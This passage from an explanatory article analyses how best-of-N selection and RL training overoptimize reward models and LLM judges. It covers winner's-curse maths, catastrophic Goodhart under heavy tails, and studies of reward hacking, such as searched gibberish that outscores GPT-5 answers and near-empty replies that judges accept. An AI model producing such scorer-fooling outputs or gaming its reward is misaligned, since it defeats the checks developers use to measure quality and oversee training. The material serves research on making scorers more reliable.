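| Wrong answers have the higher mean | Accuracy falls, then rises toward 1 | Accuracy keeps falling |

The example above, with means 1 and 0 and standard deviations 1 and 1.5, belongs in the top right. The two maxima are level when

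1 + √(2 log n) = 1.5 · √(2 log n)

so √(2 log n) is 2, log n is 2, and n is e², or about 7.4. In general the crossover is

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in spreads)²) )

Yano and colleagues present n* as a rough scale for the turning point, not the exact best N, because the formula ignores factors such as how often the model is right. If half of the model's answers are correct, best-of-N accuracy rises from 50% with one draw to 61% with two and peaks at 65% with five. It then falls to 59% with 20 draws, 45% with 100 and 21% with 1,000. In all of these cases, the scorer has a 71% chance of scoring a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

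The formula for n* tells the system roughly when to stop drawing. A different calculation shows which candidate to return from a batch it has already drawn. The odds that an answer with score s is correct are the odds before scoring times the ratio of the two densities:

L(s) = 1.5 · exp( −(s − 1)²/2 + s²/4.5 )

The factor 1.5 is there because the narrower bell curve is taller. To find the score with the highest ratio, take the logarithm, differentiate it, and set the result to zero:

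−(s − 1) + s/2.25 = 0

This gives s = 2.25/1.25 = 1.8. Completing the square gives the whole shape:

log L(s) = log 1.5 + 0.4 − (5/18) · (s − 1.8)²

The ratio depends only on how far the score is from 1.8, above or below, so the candidate most likely to be correct is the one whose score is nearest to 1.8. How often the model is right doesn't change this rule, because it multiplies every candidate's odds by the same number. For a model that is right half the time, the chances are as follows.

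| Score | Chance that the answer is correct |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 48% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 1.8 | 69% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 12% |

An answer that scores above 3.5 is less likely to be correct than one picked at random. As the number of candidates grows, choosing the one with the score nearest to 1.8 approaches 69% accuracy, the most that any rule based on these scores alone can achieve. The accuracy of best-of-N approaches zero as candidates are added.

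This rule rejects the winner when the average of the two highest scores is above 1.8, because the runner-up is then nearer to the peak. With top scores of 2.4 and 0.9, the average is 1.65, so the rule keeps the winner. With 4.0 and 0.9, the average is 2.45, and the runner-up has a 64% chance of being correct, compared with 37% for the winner. Always discarding the winner would be the wrong choice in the first batch and the right one in the second.

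The calculation assumes that the bell curves still fit the scores far from their centres. In this example a score above 5 occurs about once in 4,300 candidates, so a developer with a few thousand labelled answers would have almost no direct evidence about such scores. If a few correct answers had much more variable scores than the bell curve allows, the most extreme scores could again be evidence of a correct answer. According to Gui and colleagues, an extreme score is evidence that a candidate belongs to the group with the heavier tail. If the tails have the same shape, it is evidence for the group with the larger spread, and only if the spreads are also equal is it evidence for the better group. Yano and colleagues found larger spreads among wrong answers in many sets of real reward-model scores, so the case in the top right of the first table is not only theoretical.

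### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

The three outcomes for independent error assumed that quality has an upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) drops this assumption and examines how the average quality of replies scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, this average returns to the average over all replies, given one further mild condition on the error. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality above the threshold grows without bound. Both results require the error to be independent of quality.

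The first result depends on whether errors or quality has the heavier tail. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme, not because both are moderately large. If errors have the heavier tail, the extreme value is almost always an error. If quality had the heavier tail, a very high score would usually reflect exceptional quality, and discarding the highest-scoring reply would throw away the best one.

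Kwa and colleagues are mainly concerned with training. When developers train a language model to maximise a reward model's score, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that the new model's replies stay within the range where the scorer is reliable. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

Here Q(x) is the original model's probability of writing reply x, and P(x) is the new model's. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical and large if the new model often writes replies that the original almost never writes.

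The KL penalty fails under heavy tails because a change that affects very few replies can raise the average score a great deal while incurring only a small penalty. Suppose the changed model produces replies scoring above some high score t with probability 10/t. These replies alone contribute at least 10 to the average score. The next table gives the KL divergence for two invented score distributions. A reply from the original model exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in one, which has a heavy tail, and e^(−t) in the other.

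| Score threshold t | Share of replies above t after the change | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the model can achieve the same rise in average score with as small a KL penalty as the developer likes, because it needs to write an extremely overrated reply only once in a very large number of attempts. Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for every heavy-tailed score distribution with a finite average. They also prove that if true quality has a light tail, a KL divergence close to zero allows no noticeable gain in average quality. A model can therefore have an enormous average score and a tiny penalty while being no better than the original. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good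 measure once it becomes a target.

The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with an ordinary penalty, the score and the divergence would both grow, and quality might then improve. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. Suppose a model can adjust the quality of its normal replies, how often it writes an overrated one, and how much the scorer overrates it. If overrated replies are rare, making the scorer overrate them more raises the average score while using little of the allowed divergence. Once the score is large, the model can raise it further by giving up some quality in its normal replies to get the rare ones overrated even more.

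A developer can prevent this by bounding the score, for instance by squashing all scores into the range from 0 to 1, so that the average score can't grow without limit. Squashing doesn't change which candidate best-of-N picks, because it keeps the scores in the same order. If the developer instead caps all scores at some level, the candidates that reach the cap tie and the system picks among them at random, which may help or hurt depending on the quality curve.

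Light tails offer only limited reassurance. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. One gave light-tailed scores to text written by a language model, but it was unclear whether its scores for random strings were light-tailed. The other, tested only on random strings, also appeared to give light-tailed scores. Yet earlier work had found that optimising against reward models can lower true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those earlier models depended on quality, which would break the assumption of independence.

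Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but selection still fails to reach the best candidates. Quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Errors have a standard deviation of 2 for candidates with quality between −1 and 1, and all other candidates are scored without error. A candidate of quality 1 needs an error of 3.5 standard deviations to score 8, while an accurately scored candidate needs a quality of 8, which is far rarer. Extreme scores therefore belong almost entirely to the noisy middle group, and selection rarely picks from the 16% of candidates with quality above 1. Kwa and colleagues say average quality approaches 0 as scores rise, but it actually approaches 1, because within the noisy group the candidates closest to 1 need the least error. Their conclusion still holds, since average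 quality would have grown without limit if the light-tailed errors had been independent of quality.

### When extreme success indicates luck

Organisation researchers have found the same pattern in the success of people and firms. In a 2012 paper in *PNAS*, Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed that when success makes further success more likely, the highest performers don't have the highest expected skill. An extreme record is then mainly a sign that early luck has compounded.

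A simple example, much cruder than a real market, shows how a higher score can predict a worse candidate. Each player has a skill between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and plays 50 rounds. For half the players, the rounds are independent and skill is the chance of winning each one. For the other half, skill is the chance of winning the first round, and every later round repeats its result. An observer sees a player's number of wins but doesn't know which kind of player it is.

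A record of 49 wins can come only from a player with independent rounds, and it implies an expected skill of 50/52, or 0.96. Only one in 51 of these players achieves a perfect record, compared with half of the players whose first result is repeated. About 96% of perfect records therefore come from repeated wins, and the expected skill of the players who hold them is only 0.67. Averaged over both kinds of player, a perfect record implies an expected skill of 0.68, lower than any record from 35 to 49 wins. This reversal occurs because the most extreme result comes mainly from the less reliable process. It doesn't require unlimited scores or a heavy tail, since performance in this example can't exceed 50.

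In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms whose luck all came from the same distribution. On average, half the firms had high skill, worth 1, and half had low skill, worth 0. A firm's performance was its skill plus a permanent, random amount of luck. In each period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. When luck followed a normal distribution, the share of high-skill firms kept rising over 100 periods. When it followed a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, the share rose at first and then fell back to its starting level of about 50%. In this case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20, because surviving that long required performance so high that it usually came from luck.

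The decline disappeared when firms drew new luck every period, even with the same heavy-tailed distribution. Survival then meant passing many separate tests, most of which required only moderately good performance, and skilled firms passed them more often. Denrell and colleagues also tried an intermediate case in which new luck was added to the old. The share of skilled firms again fell after a while if enough firms had to leave each period. A reward model that always gives the same reply the same score resembles the industry with permanent luck, since scoring the reply again only repeats the original error.

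## What changes when candidates are optimised against the scorer?

In the calculations so far, the candidates were independent draws from a model that had received no feedback from the scorer, so overrated replies appeared only as often as the model happened to write them. This no longer holds if developers have trained the model to raise the score, or if someone has searched for text that the scorer overrates.

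### Drawing, training and searching

Suppose a model writes a badly overrated reply once in a million attempts. The scorer gives it 12 points and every other reply 2. A batch of 64 independent draws has a 0.006% chance of including the overrated reply, and a system would need about 690,000 draws for an even chance.

Training can make the same reply common, even with the usual KL penalty. Let β be the weight of that penalty. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of such training, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1:

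new probability = original probability × e^(score/β) / Z

With β = 1, the ten-point advantage multiplies the odds of the overrated reply by e^10, or about 22,000. The trained model then writes that reply 2.2% of the time, so a batch of 64 has a 75% chance of containing it. With β = 0.5, the model writes it almost every time.

A search repeatedly changes a text and keeps the changes that raise the score, so it doesn't need the original model to write the reply. True quality often has a limit, because a correct answer can't become more correct. Beyond some point, any further rise in the score must come from the scorer's error. Training gets closer to that point than drawing replies from the model does, and an unrestricted search can go well past it.

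The formula describes an ideal result that real training may not reach. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified setting with a single prompt. Each training step changes a reply's probability partly in proportion to how likely the reply already is, so replies that the model almost never writes barely change in probability. They prove that scorer errors on sufficiently improbable replies barely affect the trained model, though the replies must be rarer the longer training lasts.

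Errors that do appear during training can have a much larger effect. *SWE-RM* (2025), a study of a reward model for coding agents, considers a batch whose highest-scoring attempt is wrong. Each attempt influences the update in proportion to its score, so training reinforces the wrong attempt most strongly. The model then makes similar attempts more often, and the effect compounds.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

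*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimising a measure can break its link to the goal.

In the regressional variant, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. This is the winner's curse again, and the paper suggests Bayes' rule as the remedy.

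In the extremal variant, the measure relates to the goal differently at extreme values. For example, an instrument may underestimate the wind speed once the wind is too strong for it to withstand. A model that is too simple can also cause this, like the straight line that predicted the worst discount would be the best. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between these two variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

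The causal variant arises when someone changes the measure without changing what normally produces it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Among independent draws, the longer answers would still be more informative on average. But a model trained on the scores can make its answers longer without making them more informative, and the correlation then disappears.

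The adversarial variant involves another party with different goals. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly untrue, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Someone who searches for text that a reward model overrates acts like the breeders. A trained model can produce the same result without intending to cheat, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward. *Scaling Laws* describes the models of 2022 as unlikely to be capable of adversarial strategies, and warns that its results might not extend to models that are.

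The regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law can arise from selection alone, so both can affect independent draws. The causal variant requires a change in how the candidates are produced. Training and search both make such a change, so they add new kinds of error to those already present in plain sampling.

### High scores for meaningless text

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for meaningless text that would score well on two open reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen. The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. The team ran two versions of the search, each producing eight texts for each of 100 prompts, and compared the texts' scores with those of GPT-5's answers and random gibberish.

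| Text | Average score, Llama-based model | Share beating GPT-5 | Average score, Qwen-based model | Share beating GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random gibberish | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1% |
| First search | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Second search | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

Both reward models gave random gibberish low scores, so they don't simply overrate anything unfamiliar. The flaw is narrow, since the Llama-based model's average score fell from above 30 to about 7 when Zhang and colleagues cut the last eighth from the texts found by the first search. Best-of-N with an ordinary language model would be very unlikely to produce such text. The search found it using only the reward model's scores, without a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues leave retraining the reward models on such examples to future work.

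Language-model judges can fail on much simpler inputs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*). The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking very short replies with no real content as correct. The model had begun writing these replies during training, and nobody had designed them to fool the judge.

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on five sets of reasoning questions, using ten empty or nearly empty replies. They also gave each judge the correct answer, so the judge only had to check whether the reply matched it.

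| Judge | Replies wrongly accepted, on average | Highest rate for one reply on one question set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 31% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12% | 58% |
| o1 | 6% | 37% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote over five judgments lowered the average rate from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the question from the judge's instructions worked better in mathematics. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 88% to zero on one set of school problems, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions.

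Retraining the judge fixed most of the problem. An earlier team had already reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average rate to 1.1% by training it on 160,000 graded answers. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 replies cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. This reduced the average to 0.1% and the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%, with almost no change in agreement with human graders. None of the ten test replies appeared among the added examples, so the fix extended to similar new inputs. But a new search against the retrained judge would be a stronger test than these ten fixed replies.

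Trimming the highest-scoring candidates can't help when a judge only answers yes or no. An empty reply that the judge accepts gets the same score as a correct answer, and trimming can't separate tied candidates.

### Weights, selection and prompts

Developers can also optimise against a scorer by revising the instructions they give the model. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, published in September 2026, Vansh Wahi compares this with training the model's weights and selecting among its outputs. He cites a working system in which a revised prompt raised the share of explanations a judge approved from 23% to 80%, but didn't change the system's precision at identifying defects. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary.

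Wahi's main example has only five possible outputs and two scorers, so he can calculate every result exactly.

| Output | How often the model writes it | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A single draw has an average quality of 0.31. Scorer A overrates the two rarest outputs. With this scorer, best-of-N reaches a quality of 0.68 at eight candidates, then declines towards 0.10 as output e is selected most of the time. Wahi models weight training with the KL-penalty formula. As the penalty weakens, quality rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty he considers. His stand-in for prompting can shift probability only along one fixed direction and by a limited amount. Quality ends at 0.60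 because the stand-in can't put all the probability on e.

Scorer B overrates output a, which the model already writes half the time. Under this scorer, selection and weight training lower quality from the start, and prompting does no better, with quality ending at 0.04. Limits on how far a method can move the model therefore help with rare errors, but not with errors that are already common.

The same is true of trimming. Under scorer A, discarding the top 4% of outputs removes d and e, and best-of-N then approaches the ideal quality of 0.90. Under scorer B, the top 4% are all copies of a, and discarding them leaves many more copies. To remove every copy of a, the cut-off would have to discard half of everything the model writes.

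A method that changes the model's behaviour more is not necessarily more vulnerable to the scorer's errors. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless. The scorer gives the second a score of 1 and the others 0. One method changes the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, and the other to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The first change is more than 20 times as large in KL divergence, but it lowers the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15, while the second raises it to 0.40.

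These are calculations about invented distributions, and Wahi ran no new experiments with language models. He also notes that real systems combine the methods, so a prompt can make a flaw more common, selection can then favour it, and training on the selected outputs can make it permanent.

### Training against a fixed cut-off

Suppose developers in the coat example train the model on a trimmed score, so that any reply above 7 points earns nothing. The long, confident wrong answer scored 7.8, but a slightly shorter version might score 6.9. Training would reinforce that version because it would stay under the cut-off and still beat the correct answer, which scored 6.1.

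Training with a KL penalty can concentrate replies just below a cut-off. Suppose the original model's scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cut-off removes the top 1% (scores above 2.33). Only 2.4% of the original replies score within half a point below the cut-off, but the formula for the KL penalty gives 80% after ideal training on the trimmed score with β = 0.2.

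This crowding isn't necessarily harmful. The formula multiplies the probability of every reply with a given score by the same factor, so the mix of good and bad replies at each score doesn't change. If expected quality peaks just below the cut-off, the developers want the replies to be there. In Wahi's example, training on scorer A with d and e excluded would lead the model to c, the best output.

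Wang and colleagues treat the choice of reward as a game in which the developer moves first and the model then responds according to the formula. They prove that if rewards must lie between 0 and some maximum, the developer should give the maximum to every reply above a certain quality threshold and 0 to every reply below it. The proof assumes that the developer knows the quality of each reply. If the developer knows only the expected quality at each score, and the expected quality is low enough at the highest scores, the same reasoning gives those scores a reward of 0, so trimming can be the best design even though the model adapts to it.

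But real training can change the mix of replies at a given score, for instance by adding length without information. A cut-off that suited the original model may then be wrong for the trained one. The gibberish experiment suggests that a search can also find bad replies below a cut-off. During the second search on the Llama-based model, the average score climbed from −18 to 44, passing through the range of GPT-5's answers. A search that stopped in that range would probably have found gibberish that scored about as well as those answers.

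*CoRe* (2026) describes a working system that rewrites users' queries for a video search engine. Its scorer read each query only up to a fixed length and slightly overrated queries with more matching words, so during a pilot the model learned to fill the permitted length with clauses that covered several things the user might have meant. The limit also hid part of the problem, because the scorer ignored any text beyond it and still rewarded the text within it.

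Experiments with caps on the score are more encouraging, although a cap, unlike trimming, does not train the model to avoid the highest scores. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model with several fixed caps. Lower caps reduced reward hacking, and another language model more often preferred the trained model's replies to those of its starting version.

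### Hidden, changing and late cut-offs

A developer could try to stop the model from adapting by keeping the cut-off secret. This may work against a person who can't see the scores. It does little if the developer applies the cut-off during training, because replies that score above it get no reward, which reveals where it is.

Changing the cut-off at random has more effect, but the model can still adapt. Suppose the developer draws a new cut-off for each reply, anywhere between 6 and 10, and a reply above it earns 0. A reply that scores 7 passes three times in four and earns 5.25 on average, while one that scores 6 always passes and earns 6. For scores s between 6 and 10, the average reward is

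s · (10 − s) / 4

which falls throughout this range. The best score to aim for is therefore 6, the bottom of the range. With a fixed cut-off at 8, it would be just below 8. Randomness makes the model more cautious, which helps if replies that score 6 are more trustworthy than those that score 8, but it doesn't prevent overrated replies from gathering at 6.

A limit on rewards can fail completely if it moves with the model's own scores. Fu and colleagues confined rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average. After training, the model won 0% of comparisons with its starting version on one benchmark, about the same as with no limit. A likely reason is that the limit rose along with the scores. Rescaling rewards by their running minimum and maximum, which also move with the scores, gave a win rate of 67%, and a smooth curve that levels off gave 71%.

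The developer could instead train on the untrimmed score and apply the cut-off only when choosing among the finished model's replies. The model then never learns where the cut-off is, but it still learns to raise the score. In the bell-curve example, ideal training on the untrimmed score with β = 0.2 moves the average score from 0 to 5. A cut-off at 2.33 would then reject 99.6% of replies and leave no candidate in 79% of batches of 64. If the developer moved the cut-off to exclude only the top 1% of the trained model's scores, it would rise to about 7.3, and nearly all replies scoring above 5 would pass. Half of the trained model's replies score that high, whereas the original model would produce such a reply about once in 3.5 million attempts.

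A late cut-off therefore offers the most protection when the model hasn't trained on the scorer that ranks its candidates. That separation can be lost over time if developers use the candidates that survive trimming in the next round of training, because the cut-off then shapes the training data.

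## How often do language-model scorers fail at the top?

The worst replies in the last section came from training or from a deliberate search. Only measurement can show whether ordinary sampling produces overrated replies often enough to do harm. Some researchers treat the scores of a large reward model as true quality and test smaller scorers against them. Others test scorers on problems whose answers a program can check.

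### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring the true quality of best-of-N at hundreds of values of N would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used them to select among replies from a language model of the GPT-3 family.

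As N grew, the winner's score from the small model kept rising. Its gold score rose at first and then fell. To describe the curve, the team measured how far best-of-N moves away from the original model, using the KL divergence. A single draw is equally likely to land at any score quantile, while the winner's quantile has density N · u^(N−1), so the divergence is

KL = ∫₀¹ N · u^(N−1) · log( N · u^(N−1) ) du = log N − (N − 1)/N

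If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score over a single draw was close to

gain = d · (α − β · d)

where α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the scorer's errors eat into the improvement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates. They then tested it on up to 60,000, and its predictions were accurate.

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of candidates, so N must be enormous before the gain returns to zero.

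| Candidates drawn | Share of the peak gain |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 86% |
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 74% |
| 60,000 | 56% |
| About 5 million | 0% |

Drawing ten times the optimal number of candidates reduces the gain by 8%, and the highest-scoring of 60,000 candidates is still far better than a random pick. A curve like this can therefore keep falling as many more candidates are added before selection becomes worse than picking at random.

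If true quality and the scorers' errors had followed independent bell curves, gold scores would have kept rising, as the third section explained. Gold scores fell instead, so the errors either had another shape or depended on quality.

Selecting with a larger reward model, or one trained on more comparisons, led to higher gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection, because its replies were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same N.

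The gold model is itself a fallible reward model with the same architecture as the scorers, which is a weakness of the design. If both give long replies too high a score, the experiment counts the extra length as quality. A careful person might find a larger fall in quality than the experiment measured.

### How much selection a given amount of data supports

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models to find out how the best achievable quality depends on the number of comparisons. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their scorers had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the scorers on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies each. For each scorer, they looked for the N that gave the highest average gold score.

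The gain at that best N grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For ten versions of the smallest scorer, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a formula based on log M and 57% for a straight line in M. The first two are too close to tell apart using the smallest scorer alone, but the square root fit clearly better for the two larger scorers. Randomly reversing a third of the labels loosened the fit, but the pattern held.

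Their explanation starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies. In their simplified model, the quality of each reply is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the comparisons reveal nothing about any other reply. The most a scorer can do is find the best of the replies it has information about. If all of them suit the prompt, the gain is at most

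σ · √( 2 · log(1 + 2M) )

This ceiling is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. A second ceiling, σ · √(2 · KL), depends on how hard the system selects. The lower ceiling limits the gain. Drawing more candidates raises only the second, so past some point it adds scorer error without making a better result possible. Aouad and colleagues advise developers to let the KL divergence grow in step with log M. In best-of-N, a scorer trained on more comparisons can therefore support a larger N.

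A real reward model learns general features and can judge replies unlike any in its training data, so the assumption that qualities are independent is much too strict, even though the formula fits well. The measured peaks are probably also a little too high, because Aouad and colleagues chose the best N on the same prompts they used to measure the gain, a mild form of the winner's curse. Their formula describes the peak of each curve but not how far the curve falls afterwards.

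### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

Problems with checkable answers don't require a gold model. Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public dataset from 2024 with 32 replies to each prompt, each marked as correct or incorrect. The language models Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini wrote the replies. The five tasks, with about 500 prompts each, cover mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), questions from many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+) and instructions that a program can check (IFEval).

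Thirteen reward models scored all these replies, giving 65 combinations of scorer and task. For each combination, Gui and colleagues compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring replies to each prompt with the accuracy of all 32. The top four were at least as accurate in 59 combinations. The six exceptions were all in Python programming.

| Reward model, on MBPP+ | Correct program ranked above wrong one | Accuracy of top four compared with all 32 | Best N | Fall in accuracy from best N to N = 32 |
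| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

The four models at the bottom rank a wrong program above a correct one more often than not, so a random pick beats best-of-N at every N above 1. This defect is not confined to the top scores, so discarding the highest-scoring programs would still leave the others ranked backward.

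Only Eurus clearly showed the pattern that trimming is meant for, a rise followed by a fall. The 95% interval for the size of its fall was 1.8 to 10.0 points. Skywork's curve has the same shape, but its fall was too small to distinguish from chance. By this stricter standard, one of the 65 combinations showed the failure that trimming could repair.

That count is probably too low, for two reasons. The interval for Eurus is eight points wide, so a fall of two or three points in another combination could easily have gone unnoticed. Batches of 32 are also too small to reveal most defects in the top 1% of scores.

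Being better than average is also a weak test for the top four, because the highest-scoring reply can pass it and still be worse than the runner-up. The result also depends somewhat on how many top replies are included. With the top two instead of the top four, all six negative combinations stayed negative and one GPQA combination also became negative. With the top eight, Eurus moved just above zero.

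To check the method, Gui and colleagues ran it on a deliberately crude scorer that rewards wordy replies. The scorer's top four replies were worse than average on all five tasks, so the method does detect a bad scorer outside programming.

The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to be valid Python, to define the function that the problem asked for and to document it. They more often had explanatory text around the code, but were 13 percentage points less likely to include repeated examples or assertions, which are lines that test the program. These are only correlations, but they are consistent with reward models scoring code largely on its presentation.

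The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. The four programs that Eurus scored highest were correct 13.0 points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. With Claude 3 Haiku, accuracy also fell by 17.8 points between the best N and N = 32. The other five reward models in the table also did well on some models' programs and badly on others'. A developer who tests a scorer on one model's output therefore can't assume that its top scores will be as trustworthy on another's.

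### Hiding the question from the scorer

Gui and colleagues ran a second experiment with larger batches. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH and 1,319 school-level word problems from GSM8K, and four open reward models scored them. When the reward models were given both question and answer, accuracy showed no statistically clear fall for any of the eight pairings of reward model and dataset, even when selecting from all 256 answers.

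The team then gave the scorers the answers without the questions. On the MATH problems, this lowered the best N for one scorer, Tulu 3 8B, from 64 to 4. Accuracy fell by 6.0 points between 4 and 256 candidates, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 8.8.

The answer-only test changed the message format as well as removing the question, so its result alone doesn't show that a scorer starts rewarding answers for how they look when it can't see the question. A reward model normally receives the question as a message from the user and the answer as a message from the assistant, but in this test it received the answer as the user's message. Gui and colleagues therefore ran two controls that kept the normal format. One replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", and the other paired each answer with the question from a different problem.

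| What Tulu 3 8B received | Correct answer ranked above wrong one | Accuracy of top 1% compared with all answers | Best N | Fall from best N to N = 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points (unclear) |
| Answer only, as the user's message | 58% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 70% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points (unclear) |
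| Wrong question and answer | 61% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 points (unclear) |

Tulu did nearly as well with the placeholder as with the real question, so the missing information can't be the whole explanation. The change of format is the likelier cause, although no control tested it separately. Even a mismatched question hurt performance less than the unusual format did.

The highest-scoring answers in the failing condition were shorter than the others, contained fewer equations and were less likely to state a final answer in the expected form. Removing the question didn't harm every scorer. Skywork's 4-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen3, kept improving up to N = 256 in the answer-only format, and none of the four reward models showed a clear fall on GSM8K.

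The cause may be an ordinary mistake, which is worrying for developers. Tulu worked well up to 64 candidates in its normal format, and this kind of formatting error is easy to make in a working system. Sending the messages in the right format would remove the cause, while trimming would only address its effects.

### Ten thousand answers per problem

Yano and colleagues looked much further into the upper tail. They used a public dataset with 10,000 answers to each problem, covering GSM8K, MATH, formal proofs and programming contests. This gave them 2,878 cases, each pairing a problem with a model that answered it. They scored the answers with six reward models ranked near the top of RewardBench 2.

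Yano and colleagues report the spread of scores for correct and wrong answers in three sets of answers. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 combinations of reward model and answer set, but wrong answers had the larger spread in 16. The third section linked this pattern to a rise and then a fall, at least if scores follow bell curves. When Yano and colleagues looked at cases individually, they found it in 71%.

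Yet accuracy fell in far fewer than 71% of cases. For the four reward models with full results, accuracy over all problems rose with every doubling of N from 32 to 8,192, though it fell among the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking.

| Reward model | Problems | N = 32 | N = 512 | N = 2,048 | N = 8,192 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | All | 33.5% | 37.3% | 38.7% | 39.5% |
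| | Reward hacking | 15.7% | 16.1% | 14.2% | 4.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | All | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.1% | 37.5% |
| | Reward hacking | 25.2% | 26.1% | 25.0% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | All | 32.6% | 35.5% | 36.6% | 37.3% |
| | Reward hacking | 15.8% | 15.8% | 13.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B RB2 | All | 31.5% | 33.4% | 34.0% | 34.3% |
| | Reward hacking | 19.0% | 17.4% | 14.7% | 5.7% |

A fifth reward model, RAMO, showed reward hacking particularly often.

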